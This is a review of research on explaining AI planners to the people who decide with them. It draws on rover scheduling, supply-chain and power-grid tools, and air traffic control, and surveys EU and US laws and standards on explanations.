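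Suppose a low reading on the river gauge is three times as likely on a dry day as on a day when the bridge floods. A flood probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and the low reading changes them to 1 to 12, or about 8%. If dark clouds are twice as likely on a flood day and independent of the gauge reading, seeing them too changes the odds to 1 to 6, or about 14%. The commander can see whether each observation raises or lowers the flood probability and how strongly, and can ignore the gauge if it seems faulty.

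Le and colleagues found that this approach led to more accurate decisions than either recommendations or explanations alone. It also reduced people's reliance on the AI, but compared with giving recommendations, it slightly increased under-reliance, which means rejecting correct help. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same approach to images and demonstrates it with a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

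However, in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the approach did not improve decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against each option. In the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, leaving out the recommendation also made participants slower and less accurate.

Time and effort are therefore a serious objection to Miller's proposal. Buçinca and colleagues note that some designs that make people think harder about AI advice take longer or are less pleasant to use. One such design requires people to decide before they see the advice. This reduces over-reliance, but people generally dislike receiving help after they have made up their minds. An interactive version of evaluative AI, in which users gradually refined their ideas, seems to have avoided this dislike.

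Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best way to improve some decisions, such as those made at scale. This may apply to an air traffic controller with a dozen conflicts to resolve, but it does not apply to a commander with an hour to choose between two routes. Finding good options can be harder in planning than in diagnosis, where a doctor may have a short list of possible diseases. A planner may have to search millions of plans, and a person who considers only poor ones will get good evidence only about those. The planner could still search for promising plans and present several without recommending one.

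### Where the measures disagree

The experiments measured four different outcomes, and few of them measured more than two:

| Outcome | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Decision quality | Better plans, most clearly in one of three problems (Eifler and colleagues); accuracy no worse than with ordinary explanations (Buçinca and colleagues); a gain (Le and colleagues) and no gain (*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*) from evidence for and against |
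| Reliance | Less reliance but slightly more under-reliance (Le and colleagues); more acceptance of a correct plan when facts came one at a time (Valmeekam and colleagues) |
| Learning | Better unaided decisions after contrasts with a predicted choice (Buçinca and colleagues) |
| Satisfaction and trust | High or improved satisfaction (Krarup and colleagues; Brandão and colleagues); more trust than with full explanations, but no clear gain over none (Winikoff) |

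Participants' ratings may not reflect a real improvement. In the study by Eifler and colleagues, people with explanations found clearly better plans for the parent's afternoon, but explanations made little difference to how confident participants were that they knew which properties could go together.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or learning between people who saw the AI's choice contrasted with the one they were predicted to make and people who saw it contrasted with the one they had made. But those who saw the predicted choice reported feeling more competent, more independent and more connected to the AI. The researchers had expected that people who chose first might feel that the AI was constantly correcting them.

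Trust and preference ratings can conflict even within one study. Winikoff found that participants trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations, but preferred the full explanation in some situations. Letting people choose their favourite format may therefore not give them the one that makes them trust the system most. Neither result shows which format would help them notice a mistake.

The choice of measure also depends on how long someone will work with a planner. Buçinca and colleagues found that contrastive explanations had an advantage over ordinary ones only when participants had to decide alone, as a dispatcher does when the planner breaks down. They would have missed this benefit if they had recorded only decisions made with help.

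## Observations of planners in working use

Most participants in these experiments used a planner briefly and never had to carry out its plans. People who work with a planner for months may come to ask different questions. In the automated drilling project that Krarup and colleagues mention, users first asked about the planner's model as a whole, then about particular actions as their trust grew.

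Krarup and colleagues give two reasons why users ask about a particular action. Experts may know something that would improve the plan, and ask to expose a weakness. Other users treat the planner as an adviser and want to know what an alternative would result in. Both might ask "why drill here first?", but if the expert is right, the proper response is to change the plan rather than explain it.

The drilling account is a single paragraph with no counts, and it draws on earlier work by one of the paper's co-authors, Derek Long. Users' trust and their familiarity with the model grew over the same period, so it is unclear from the account which of these changed their questions. The account does suggest that designers should keep collecting questions after the first few weeks.

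### Why an activity is missing from a rover's day

On most earlier rover missions, science planners arranged each day's activities by hand. For NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, they enter the activities and their constraints into a program called Copilot, which builds the schedule and adds time for the rover to heat its instruments, wake up and sleep. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that explains Copilot's schedules. Agrawal and her colleagues developed it at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission for NASA.

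Copilot places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves one after placing it. The same algorithm was later going to run on the rover's processor, which has several thousand times less computing power than a laptop, so a more thorough search would take too long.

The planners consider every activity they enter mandatory, so they want to know why one is missing. Such questions were uncommon in the puzzle study. Agrawal and colleagues say that a misplaced activity is usually easier to understand, because planners can see from the schedule which constraint they forgot to enter.

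Crosscheck first finds the point in the priority order where the missing activity stops fitting. If the activity is 40th in line, Crosscheck schedules only about the first half of the activities ahead of it, then tries to add it. If it fits, the obstacle comes later in the order; otherwise, it comes earlier. Each repetition halves the range, so five or six runs are enough.

Crosscheck then works out when each of the activity's constraints could be met and looks for the smallest group of constraints that can never all be met at once. In realistic plans, this group has never contained more than three constraints. For example, an activity may have to run during a radio session, but all its permitted start times may fall outside one. The planners probably can't change the need for the radio, but they may be able to widen the range of start times.

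When a battery shortage prevents an activity from being scheduled and many earlier activities contributed to the shortage, Crosscheck lists them by how much energy they used. In the 2020 version, the list could include activities from before the battery was last full, which had not contributed to the shortage.

The explanation is accurate about Copilot but doesn't prove that the planners' wishes conflict. Because Copilot never moves an activity, it can leave one out even when another arrangement would fit everything in. The conflicts that Eifler and colleagues compute hold for every possible plan.

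Agrawal and colleagues held weekly test sessions with the science planners and report positive feedback. In most cases, users could tell what to change from the note attached to the missing activity alone. But some terms were unfamiliar, and to understand the whole display, users had to know that Copilot works in order of priority. This is the developers' own account from before the landing, and it doesn't compare planners who had Crosscheck with planners who didn't.

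### When the rover makes its own schedule

Crosscheck explained a single schedule with fixed durations, but activities on Mars rarely take exactly as long as predicted. On an earlier rover, they finished on average 28% sooner than that because planners had allowed extra time for safety, and the rover sat idle for the time left over.

*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that a planner on board Perseverance entered regular operation on 5 October 2023. It can reschedule activities when earlier ones finish early or late, so people on Earth now need to predict what the rover might do with a plan before they send it. Afterwards, they may need to find out why it did something else. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, studied the tools that operators would need to reconstruct and explain decisions made on board. Agrawal and colleagues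 had left to future work the related question of how to change a plan so that an activity would probably still happen if earlier ones ran late.

Chien (2026) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that by December 2025 the onboard planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days and carried out more than 12,000 activities. These figures come from one of Crosscheck's developers. They are good evidence that the mission relies on the planner, but they don't show how often its decisions surprised the people on Earth or whether an explanation helped.

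Explanations were also only a small part of how the team came to rely on the planner. According to a JPL timeline, development began in 2016 and a testing campaign began in October 2021, two years before the planner went into use. The team had also used Copilot in rehearsals and from the day of the landing.

### Asking "what if" in plain English

Microsoft uses an optimisation program to decide which servers to send to which data centres, and when. The program produces a new solution every hour. Planners, who know the business but usually not the mathematics, check that the solution meets business needs and override it if necessary. They also have to make sure that others carry it out.

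In *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023) describe OptiGuide, a system they built at Microsoft so that planners could put questions to the planning program in plain English. They report that answering one "what if" question previously took more than three operators and an engineer.

A coffee company example illustrates the method. If a planner asks what would happen without shipments from supplier 1 to roastery 2, a language model translates the question into a line of code that sets those shipments to zero. The optimisation program solves the changed problem, and the language model describes the new plan and its cost. The method resembles the hypothetical plans of Krarup and colleagues, but users can word the question as they like.

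Li and colleagues list six common types of question from Microsoft's planners, and only one asks why the program made a decision. Planners also asked whether the system covers a particular region or supplier, whether a resource is available, what will arrive on a given date and how much a supplier's stock has varied, and they requested charts. Li and colleagues don't give counts for each type, so "why" questions may still have been the most common. But software that answered only contrastive questions would have been little help with the other five.

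In tests on five supply-chain problems, OptiGuide reached 93% accuracy with the language model GPT-4 when given examples of the same kind of question. For unfamiliar kinds of question, accuracy was at best 84%. A set of similar questions counted as correct only if every answer was right. On Microsoft's own problem, accuracy was above 90%, again only for familiar kinds of question. *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (2025), a review, repeats this figure as the accuracy in practice without mentioning this limit.

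Planners may find the remaining errors hard to notice. Li and colleagues saw cases where the code ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for instance because it matched the wrong name. OptiGuide can also misinterpret an ambiguous question. A planner who asks whether servers could arrive fifteen days earlier may mean fifteen days before the planned date or before the deadline. Better language models will probably write better code, but the planner would still have to specify which date they meant.

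*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by researchers from Microsoft and MIT, reports accuracy of around 90%. The system answers only the most common "what if" questions, and planners can see which types it supports. The researchers estimate that it has saved planners about 23% of the time they spend investigating these plans, and they quote two enthusiastic planners. These claims come from the system's developers, who give no method for the estimate and don't report how often planners acted on a wrong answer.

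The follow-up also describes a tool for tracking changes in demand. Every month, planners must explain why the forecast number of servers has changed. The tool generates a report that lists each change, who made it and what input led to it, and flags possible errors. Simchi-Levi and colleagues say this takes minutes instead of about a week. The report shows where changes in the forecast came from, which planners could not learn by comparing alternative plans.

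### Power grid operators in the Netherlands

TenneT operates the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands. When a line is likely to carry too much power, TenneT's operators can redirect some of the flow by changing the connections inside substations. A tool called GridOptions proposes such changes up to 24 hours ahead. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool screens possible configurations with fast power-flow calculations, and that its use has shown that even simple changes could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%.

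For *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested GridOptions in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it, one at a time. Viebahn and Ayedh work for TenneT.

Operators first see a table of what will happen under the default strategy. They find the hours with congestion, then open a second table to see which parts of the grid would be overloaded and by how much. Next, they add the proposed strategies to the first table, choose one and check its effects in the same way. Finally, they can open a drawing of the substation that shows which switches to operate. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew the switching actions.

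Viebahn and colleagues class the tool as an example of Miller's evaluative AI. All eight operators completed the 11 test tasks, four of them without help. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100, and they differed in how much transparency they wanted. Because these eight were the only users, the averages don't depend on who volunteered, unlike those from the interviews with air traffic controllers.

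Three of the operators then worked more freely with the tool and rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at zero. The workload score probably reflects the test more than the tool. The researchers chose two of the three for their excellent results in the earlier tasks, and they acknowledge that ratings might have differed in a more stressful situation. The test also included no poor proposals, so it can't show whether operators would notice one.

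Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, later criticised GridOptions and similar tools for offering only one-way assistance. Koster's 2025 master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, makes the same criticism and argues that good decisions under uncertainty need two-way communication. Both works offer judgments about design, not measurements, and they are not independent because Koster contributed to both.

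The recorded sessions support the criticism, though. Apart from choosing which data to load, the operators used the tool only to choose how to view existing results. An operator who knew a switch was under repair could pass over the strategies that used it, but couldn't ask for new ones that avoided it. None of the 20 steps the researchers recorded involved checking how uncertain the forecast was, even though wind and solar power make congestion harder to predict.

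### An American trial with one operator

Grid operators also have to prepare for the sudden loss of any single line, transformer or generator. ACAT, a tool from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, uses a neural network to recommend what to do if such a loss would overload other equipment or push voltages outside their limits. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues tried an early version with a single participant in a replica control room (*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, 2022). He worked through seven emergencies on a model grid, both with and without ACAT.

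He said that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. One reason was that ACAT identified places in the grid by number, while operators know substations by name. Converting the numbers would take time in an emergency, and the manual for the trial allowed only 15 minutes to correct the most serious voltage problems. In four of the seven emergencies, he took longer with ACAT than on his first attempt without it.

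ACAT's advice also conflicted with normal practice, because it often recommended cutting off some customers' power, which operators do only as a last resort. The participant resolved every emergency without doing so, and in most of them he trusted ACAT less than the written procedures. Explaining these recommendations would not have made them good advice, and Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making the system more transparent may not be enough to build trust.

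ACAT may still have helped in some cases. After the loss of one transformer, the participant's solution with ACAT disturbed the grid about half as much as his first solution without it. But he took about twice as long, and practice could account for some of the improvement because he had seen the same emergency before.

In another emergency, he used a simulation to find a solution that removed every problem, then carried out a shorter version because he was confident it would be enough. Some equipment remained outside its limits. His decision would have counted as a success in an experiment that recorded only the solution he chose in the simulation.

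In these two trials, TenneT's operators were planning up to a day ahead on their own grid, whereas the American participant was dealing with emergencies on a grid he had only just learned. Either difference could account for the results, so the trials do not show that operators prefer a choice of strategies to a single recommendation.

### Three ways of handling uncertainty

Experienced air traffic controllers already have their own ways of handling uncertainty, and a planner has to fit in with them. For a field study published in 2016, researchers observed controllers at work in two centres run by the Swiss company skyguide, talked with them and studied documents. The centres handled aircraft en route, between departure and arrival. The controllers dealt with uncertainty in three ways.

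Decision-makers sometimes reduced uncertainty by finding out more. For example, an air traffic controller who is unsure whether two aircraft will pass too close can select both on the screen, and a tool uses their present courses to calculate the smallest distance between them. Acknowledging uncertainty means accepting that the answer isn't yet known and preparing for more than one outcome. A controller might leave extra room around an aircraft that could climb more slowly than expected.

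Controllers also sometimes increased uncertainty on purpose, to give others more freedom to meet their own goals. For instance, letting a pilot choose when to begin a descent would make the aircraft's path harder to predict but might save fuel. A planner that only minimised uncertainty would penalise this choice.

The researchers made recommendations about alerts, prediction tools and flexibility. One of the centres' tools warns controllers when they enter an instruction that it calculates is unsafe. It shows how close the aircraft are expected to come to each other and how long it will be until they do. To judge such a warning, a controller needs to know what path the tool assumes for each aircraft. If it assumes that the pilot will descend at once, the warning may be false, and the controller may have a good reason for leaving the time of descent open.

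This adds to the survey by Zou and Borst, in which one controller said that air traffic control does not work with probabilities. Controllers may manage uncertainty all day and still have little use for a percentage. A planner could help them by showing how long they can delay a decision, or which later options an instruction would rule out. In the convoy example, the commander might want to know how far the convoy can drive before committing to the bridge or the long road.

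### Responsibility and unreported failures

Observation can reveal problems that an invented task leaves out. Students choosing between two vehicles didn't have to translate a bus number into a substation name, because the researchers designed every symbol for the task. The students also didn't have to answer to anyone for their choice. Microsoft's planners have to answer for theirs, which is probably why they find a report of who changed the forecast useful even when it doesn't affect the plan.

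It is much harder to tell from these cases whether the explanations caused any improvement. Microsoft introduced its system together with online courses and a new interface, and the rover team had years of testing and training. Most of the evaluations also lack a comparison with people who did the same work without the tool:

| Tool | People observed | Comparison with work without it | Effect of wrong advice or answers |
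|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling planner (Krarup and colleagues) | No number given | None | Not reported |
| Crosscheck (Agrawal and colleagues) | Science planners, no number given | None | Not reported |
| OptiGuide and its successor (Li and colleagues; Simchi-Levi and colleagues) | No number given | Developers' estimate of time saved | Errors described, but not their effect on planners |
| GridOptions (Viebahn and colleagues) | 8 operators, 3 of them in recorded sessions | None | Not tested |
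| ACAT (Wenskovitch and colleagues) | 1 operator | The same emergencies with and without it | Operator avoided unnecessary power cuts |

The ACAT trial had the best comparison but only one participant, and it was the only trial with clearly unfavourable results. That may be a coincidence, since ACAT was an early prototype. But developers wrote most of the favourable accounts, and they have more reason to report a success than to report that planners stopped using a tool.

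Even an honest account would leave out errors that planners don't notice. If OptiGuide answers a question for the wrong date and the planner believes the answer, nobody complains, and the minutes saved count as a benefit. Finding such errors would require sampling past questions, asking the planners what they had meant, and working out the answers again without the language model.

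## What laws and official standards now require

The law requires some explanations whether or not they improve anyone's decisions. In Europe, the strongest requirements serve people affected by a decision, who may want to contest it, and courts, which have to review it. Fewer rules require explanations for the dispatcher or official who must accept or reject a plan, and most of those rules are advisory or do not apply yet.

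### A refused phone contract

An Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The score it disclosed suggested very good credit standing, even though the operator had treated her as unable to pay.

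The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), confirmed that the claimant, CK, had a right to an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

The words "actually applied" rule out a merely plausible account. If the real assessment differed from the score that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, the company has to explain the difference. If the same requirement applied to a language-model planner, the planner would fail it by justifying its route with a river gauge it never used.

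One paragraph of the judgment says that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The press release by the Court of Justice of the European Union is worded just as cautiously, saying that such information "could in particular be appropriate". A company may therefore be able to comply by giving this kind of counterfactual explanation, but the judgment does not require one.

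This kind of information is closer to the switching point in the convoy example than to the slope, because it concerns changes that would have altered the result. But the Court did not limit it to changes that a person can make. A court-appointed expert thought the company should disclose date of birth, among other data. If CK learned that she would have got the contract had she been ten years older, she might argue that the score was unfair, but she could do nothing to improve it. The paragraph also covers only personal data, not the weights or the pass mark, and the judgment does not require the company to disclose how often its scores are wrong.

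The expert had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and a year of scores calculated the same way, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice of the European Union left much of this checking to public bodies. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake was incompatible with the GDPR.

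These rights apply to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. They can still apply when a human makes the final decision. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. Even then, the explanation is for the person being scored, not the employee who uses the score. The judgment gives no right to an explanation to the convoy commander, whose plan involves no personal data.

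### Nitrogen permits and the AERIUS ruling

Dutch courts have gone further on information and uncertainty. From 2015, a national programme allowed farms, roads and housing projects to add nitrogen to protected nature areas, because the government expected the total to fall. The programme set aside part of the expected fall as room for new activities. Software called AERIUS calculated how much nitrogen a project would deposit and whether enough room was left, and the permit rules made its use compulsory. The plan for sharing out the room depended on AERIUS's forecasts, although the software did not search for the best allocation. In the first 18 months, applicants requested 4,299 permits and filed 3,103 notifications.

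An environmental group challenged permits for farms near protected bogs. In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the Raad van State (Council of State), the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, agreed that the programme could be a "black box" for people who wanted to contest a permit. It held that the responsible ministers had to publish their choices and the data and assumptions they had used, completely, in good time and without being asked. Opponents or their experts had to be able to check and dispute this material, and judges had to be able to use it to review the permits.

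The ministers had already published 190 factsheets with the software. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019), a commentary on the ruling, lists ten gaps the court still found. For example, the documents did not show how the ministers had estimated the share of farms that would close, or how AERIUS allowed for farmers moving animals to farms near the bogs. The documents also contained none of the calculations behind the threshold below which a project needed neither a permit nor a notification.

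Another gap concerned a forecast that seemed to conflict with measurements. The programme's forecast was that average nitrogen deposition would fall by 385 moles per hectare per year between 2012 and 2030, with 315 of these coming from existing policy instead of the programme's own measures. But the concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000, although calculated emissions had. The provincial executive that had granted the permits told the court that the forecast took this into account, but neither the programme nor its supporting documents showed how. The executive was the decision-maker, so the missing explanation was a problem for it as well as for its opponents.

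In May 2019, the Raad van State ruled that permits could no longer rely on a six-year programme because it did not provide the certainty that European nature law requires. The court accepted that the programme had to work with assumptions and safety margins, but the smaller the margin, the more certain the effect of a measure had to be. The overall uncertainty also could not be so great that nobody could tell whether the nature areas would suffer. A promise to monitor the results and correct the programme later could not replace certainty beforehand. Because these requirements come from European nature law, they don't extend to a delivery schedule or a crew roster.

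Benhadi traces the duty to disclose to two earlier rulings on noise. In the first, from 2015, a minister had approved changes to a ring road in Groningen without publishing the coordinates used in the noise model. The minister argued that opponents could have made an appointment to see them. The court held that the minister should have attached the data to the noise report, published them digitally if too large, or at least stated where people could inspect them. An expert needed the coordinates to check and reproduce the calculation. In 2016, the court applied the same rule to another noise study.

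None of these rulings requires an authority to show what a different choice would have led to. But an expert who can reproduce a calculation can usually change an input and run it again, so disclosure can help opponents answer counterfactual questions themselves.

Publishing the inputs does not always show which of them affected the result. Benhadi mentions a 2014 case in which the input data included a correction for peak noise that the rules did not allow. The software automatically ignored the correction, so it had no effect. Someone who read only the list of inputs would have wrongly concluded that the correction had lowered the result. Benhadi therefore considers the programming choices at least as important as the data.

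According to De Poorter and Goossens (2019), in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht*, the Dutch Supreme Court adopted the approach of the AERIUS ruling in 2018, and the Central Appeals Tribunal, which hears social security cases, did so in 2019. The Raad van State refined the approach in July 2018 by distinguishing tailored from standard input data.

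The Raad van State also advises on draft laws. Its *Digitalisering wetgeving en bestuursrechtspraak* (2021) says that the points it considers when doing so include the duty to disclose and whether a human decision-maker can properly depart from an automated result. In a review of administrative law, the law firm Stibbe (2026) called a bill to strengthen the safeguards in the general administrative law act a valuable step for algorithmic decision-making.

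De Poorter and Goossens doubt that disclosure is enough to protect people. A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because judges and officials lack expertise, or because it is too complex for anyone to follow. Publishing more data mainly helps with secrecy. They also argue that an authority should have to make sure that an algorithm has been applied carefully, as it already must with an outside adviser's investigation. This duty would give officials a reason to demand explanations for their own use from software suppliers.

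### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets out duties towards both the people who use an AI system and the people it affects. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include some of the planners listed in Annex III, such as those that dispatch ambulances or assign work to people according to their behaviour or personal traits. Annex III also lists safety components used in operating road traffic and supplying water, gas and electricity. It would usually not cover a planner for warehouse robots.

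Some planners may not count as AI under the Act. In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission excluded certain mathematical optimisation systems from the definition. A linear program and a neural network that produced the same roster could therefore come under different rules.

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the accuracy deployers can expect and the known circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, where applicable, and specify the input data, where appropriate.

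The accuracy figure describes the system in general. An ambulance dispatcher might learn that the estimated travel times are usually accurate to within two minutes, and that snow makes them less reliable. But Article 13 does not require the provider to show how uncertain tonight's estimate is. For the convoy, the instructions could include how often past convoys arrived on time without mentioning today's 20% chance of a flood.

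Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Under Article 14, a dispatcher can reject a plan but has no right to see what another plan would lead to. The 2024 vehicle experiment suggests that the power to reject a plan may not be enough to catch mistakes.

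Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a system listed in Annex III if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in CK's case, this right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated. But it excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that lost power because of a grid planner could not rely on it. Article 86 may also encourage deployers to choose planners that supply the information they need for these explanations.

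An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of these duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial guide to the changes, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

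The postponed Annex III uses include employment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were not ready.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. It therefore postpones Articles 13 and 14, which are in section 2. Article 86's status is less clear. The article is in a different chapter and is not among the eleven changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, which are defined in section 1, so someone could argue that the right it grants has no effect until that section applies.

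The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category for regulated products. Software used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A scheduler that only makes a machine run more efficiently could therefore be permanently exempt from these duties. Under the Omnibus, providers and deployers also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support this knowledge.

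### Explanations for operators and for auditors

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users during their work. Development and post-operational explainability is for developers, the authorities that certify a system and the investigators who examine its behaviour afterwards.

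An explanation for end users should be clear and help them judge whether the output is appropriate. Its timing and level of detail should suit the task, and users should be able to ask for more. It should show how reliable the output is, based on monitoring or a measure of uncertainty. For the other groups, the developer should identify who needs an explanation and why, choose suitable methods, and record enough data to explain the system's behaviour later.

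This division fits what controllers told Fennedy and colleagues about live traffic and later reviews. It also means that one display doesn't have to serve everyone. A certifier may need to know how a neural network behaves across thousands of cases, but that would be of little use to a controller with two minutes to act.

The concept paper does not require the indication of reliability to be a percentage, so it could be a safety margin or a warning, which may suit controllers better. For systems that collaborate closely with people, EASA also wants the system to be able to argue for a better solution and respond when the user rejects a proposal. This comes close to answering a contrastive question, although the system doesn't have to work out every alternative the user names.

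The concept paper is guidance, not law. In November 2025, EASA published a more formal proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, for public comment. Both texts focus on systems that learn from data, so they offer little guidance on a route planner that only searches or optimises.

### Rules for intelligence analysts

The most demanding rules on all four subjects apply to people. In 2015 the US Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysts' assessments. The standards mainly benefit the policymakers, military commanders and other decision-makers who have to act on those assessments.

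The directive requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, to explain uncertainty, and to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. They must also assess plausible alternatives, which the directive describes as particularly important when an unlikely event could have serious consequences.

Under the directive, an analyst who relies on an important assumption should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, the analyst should also name signs that would change the judgment. For the convoy, the assumption might be that the river gauge works. If it doesn't, the low flood forecast loses its main support and the long road may be the better choice. A reading that stays the same through hours of heavy rain would be a sign of a fault. The directive comes closer to requiring sensitivity analysis than any other text in this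 section, but it concerns whole assumptions, not small changes in an input.

The directive also assigns percentage ranges to words for probability. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. The bridge's flood risk of 20% is on the border between them, so a number would be clearer. With only ten days of river records, the plausible range of about 5% to 50% covers three of the seven categories.

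Analysts must not state how likely an event is and how confident they are in a judgment in the same sentence. This rule separates two kinds of uncertainty that the convoy planner's figure of 0.2 does not distinguish. An analyst could write that a flood is unlikely, then say in another sentence that their confidence is low because the records cover only ten days.

Friedman and colleagues drew on directives for intelligence analysts when they chose the questions for their provenance method. The comparison makes sense because a commander who receives a plan, like a minister who receives an intelligence report, has to act on work done by others. But their software meets only part of the standard set by those directives, because it can't assess alternatives.

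Directive 203 binds analysts in US intelligence agencies, not the makers of planning software. Some of its standards would be harder for software to meet, because an analyst can consider alternatives and assumptions that are not in a planner's model.

### Voluntary technical standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021. The first three principles are that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that its users should be able to understand these explanations, and that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. For example, a program that identifies birds should not name a species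 when given a picture of an apple or a very blurry bird.

A convoy planner that followed this principle would not recommend a route if the river were higher than in any of its records. It could still recommend the bridge if the weight limit were missing from its data, because nothing in the data would look unusual. The principle also doesn't specify how much uncertainty to disclose. A planner could withhold advice below a certain level of confidence and still not tell the commander whether the chance of a flood was 5% or 20%.

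IEEE 7001-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate scales for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. In a 2021 account of the draft, Winfield and colleagues describe a scale for users from 0 (no transparency) to 5. At level 3, the user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 adds continuous explanations that adapt to the user's needs.

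IEEE 7001 is one of the few standards that explicitly address counterfactual questions. Its level 4 covers what the system would do in other circumstances, but not what would result from a plan it rejected. A manufacturer or customer can also choose a lower level.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, gives guidance on methods for explaining machine learning models and other AI systems. It relates these methods to the aims of different groups and to the stages of a system's life. It is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. It can help a developer who already knows what a dispatcher needs explained. But organisations decide which methods to use, so the specification does not give the dispatcher a right to any particular explanation.

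### Binding, advisory and absent demands

In the table, "binding" refers to legal or official duties within each text's own scope, and "advisory" to guidance and voluntary standards.

| Text and whom it serves | Sensitivity | Uncertainty | Information use | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets it: people subject to automated decisions | Absent | Absent | Binding | Possible way to comply, not required |
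| Raad van State on AERIUS: interested parties and courts | Absent | Binding for nature permits | Binding | Absent |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14: deployers and human overseers | Absent | Binding from 2027 or 2028, for general accuracy | Binding from 2027 or 2028, where appropriate | Absent |
| AI Act, Article 86: affected people | Absent | Absent | Binding in part; starting date unclear | Absent |
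| EASA concept paper: end users, developers, certifiers and investigators | Absent | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory in part |
| Directive 203: people who act on intelligence | Binding on analysts, for key assumptions | Binding on analysts | Binding on analysts | Binding on analysts |
| NIST principles: users of AI systems | Absent | Advisory, as knowledge limits | Advisory | Absent |
| IEEE 7001: users, public, certifiers, investigators and lawyers | Absent | Absent | Advisory | Advisory, from level 4 for users |
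| ISO/IEC TS 6254: developers, users and others | No specific demand | No specific demand | No specific demand | No specific demand |

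## How an explanation standard could be set

An explanation standard for decision-makers would state what a planner must explain, to whom, and how to check that it does. It could list what an explanation must contain or which questions the planner must answer. It could also require tests of how well people decide with the planner's help, or give them a right to query the planner and obtain evidence from it.

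| Design | Who would probably set it | How to check compliance | How to comply on paper only | Cost when time is short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required contents | Regulator or standards body | Read a sample of disclosures | Vague stock phrases | Reading time |
| Required questions | Buyer or standards body | Put the questions to the planner | Comparisons with weak alternatives | Thinking of a question and waiting for the answer |
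| Performance test | Buyer, or a certifier in fields such as aviation | Score users on plans with known errors | Obvious errors and unusually alert users | Little during the decision, but much staff time beforehand |
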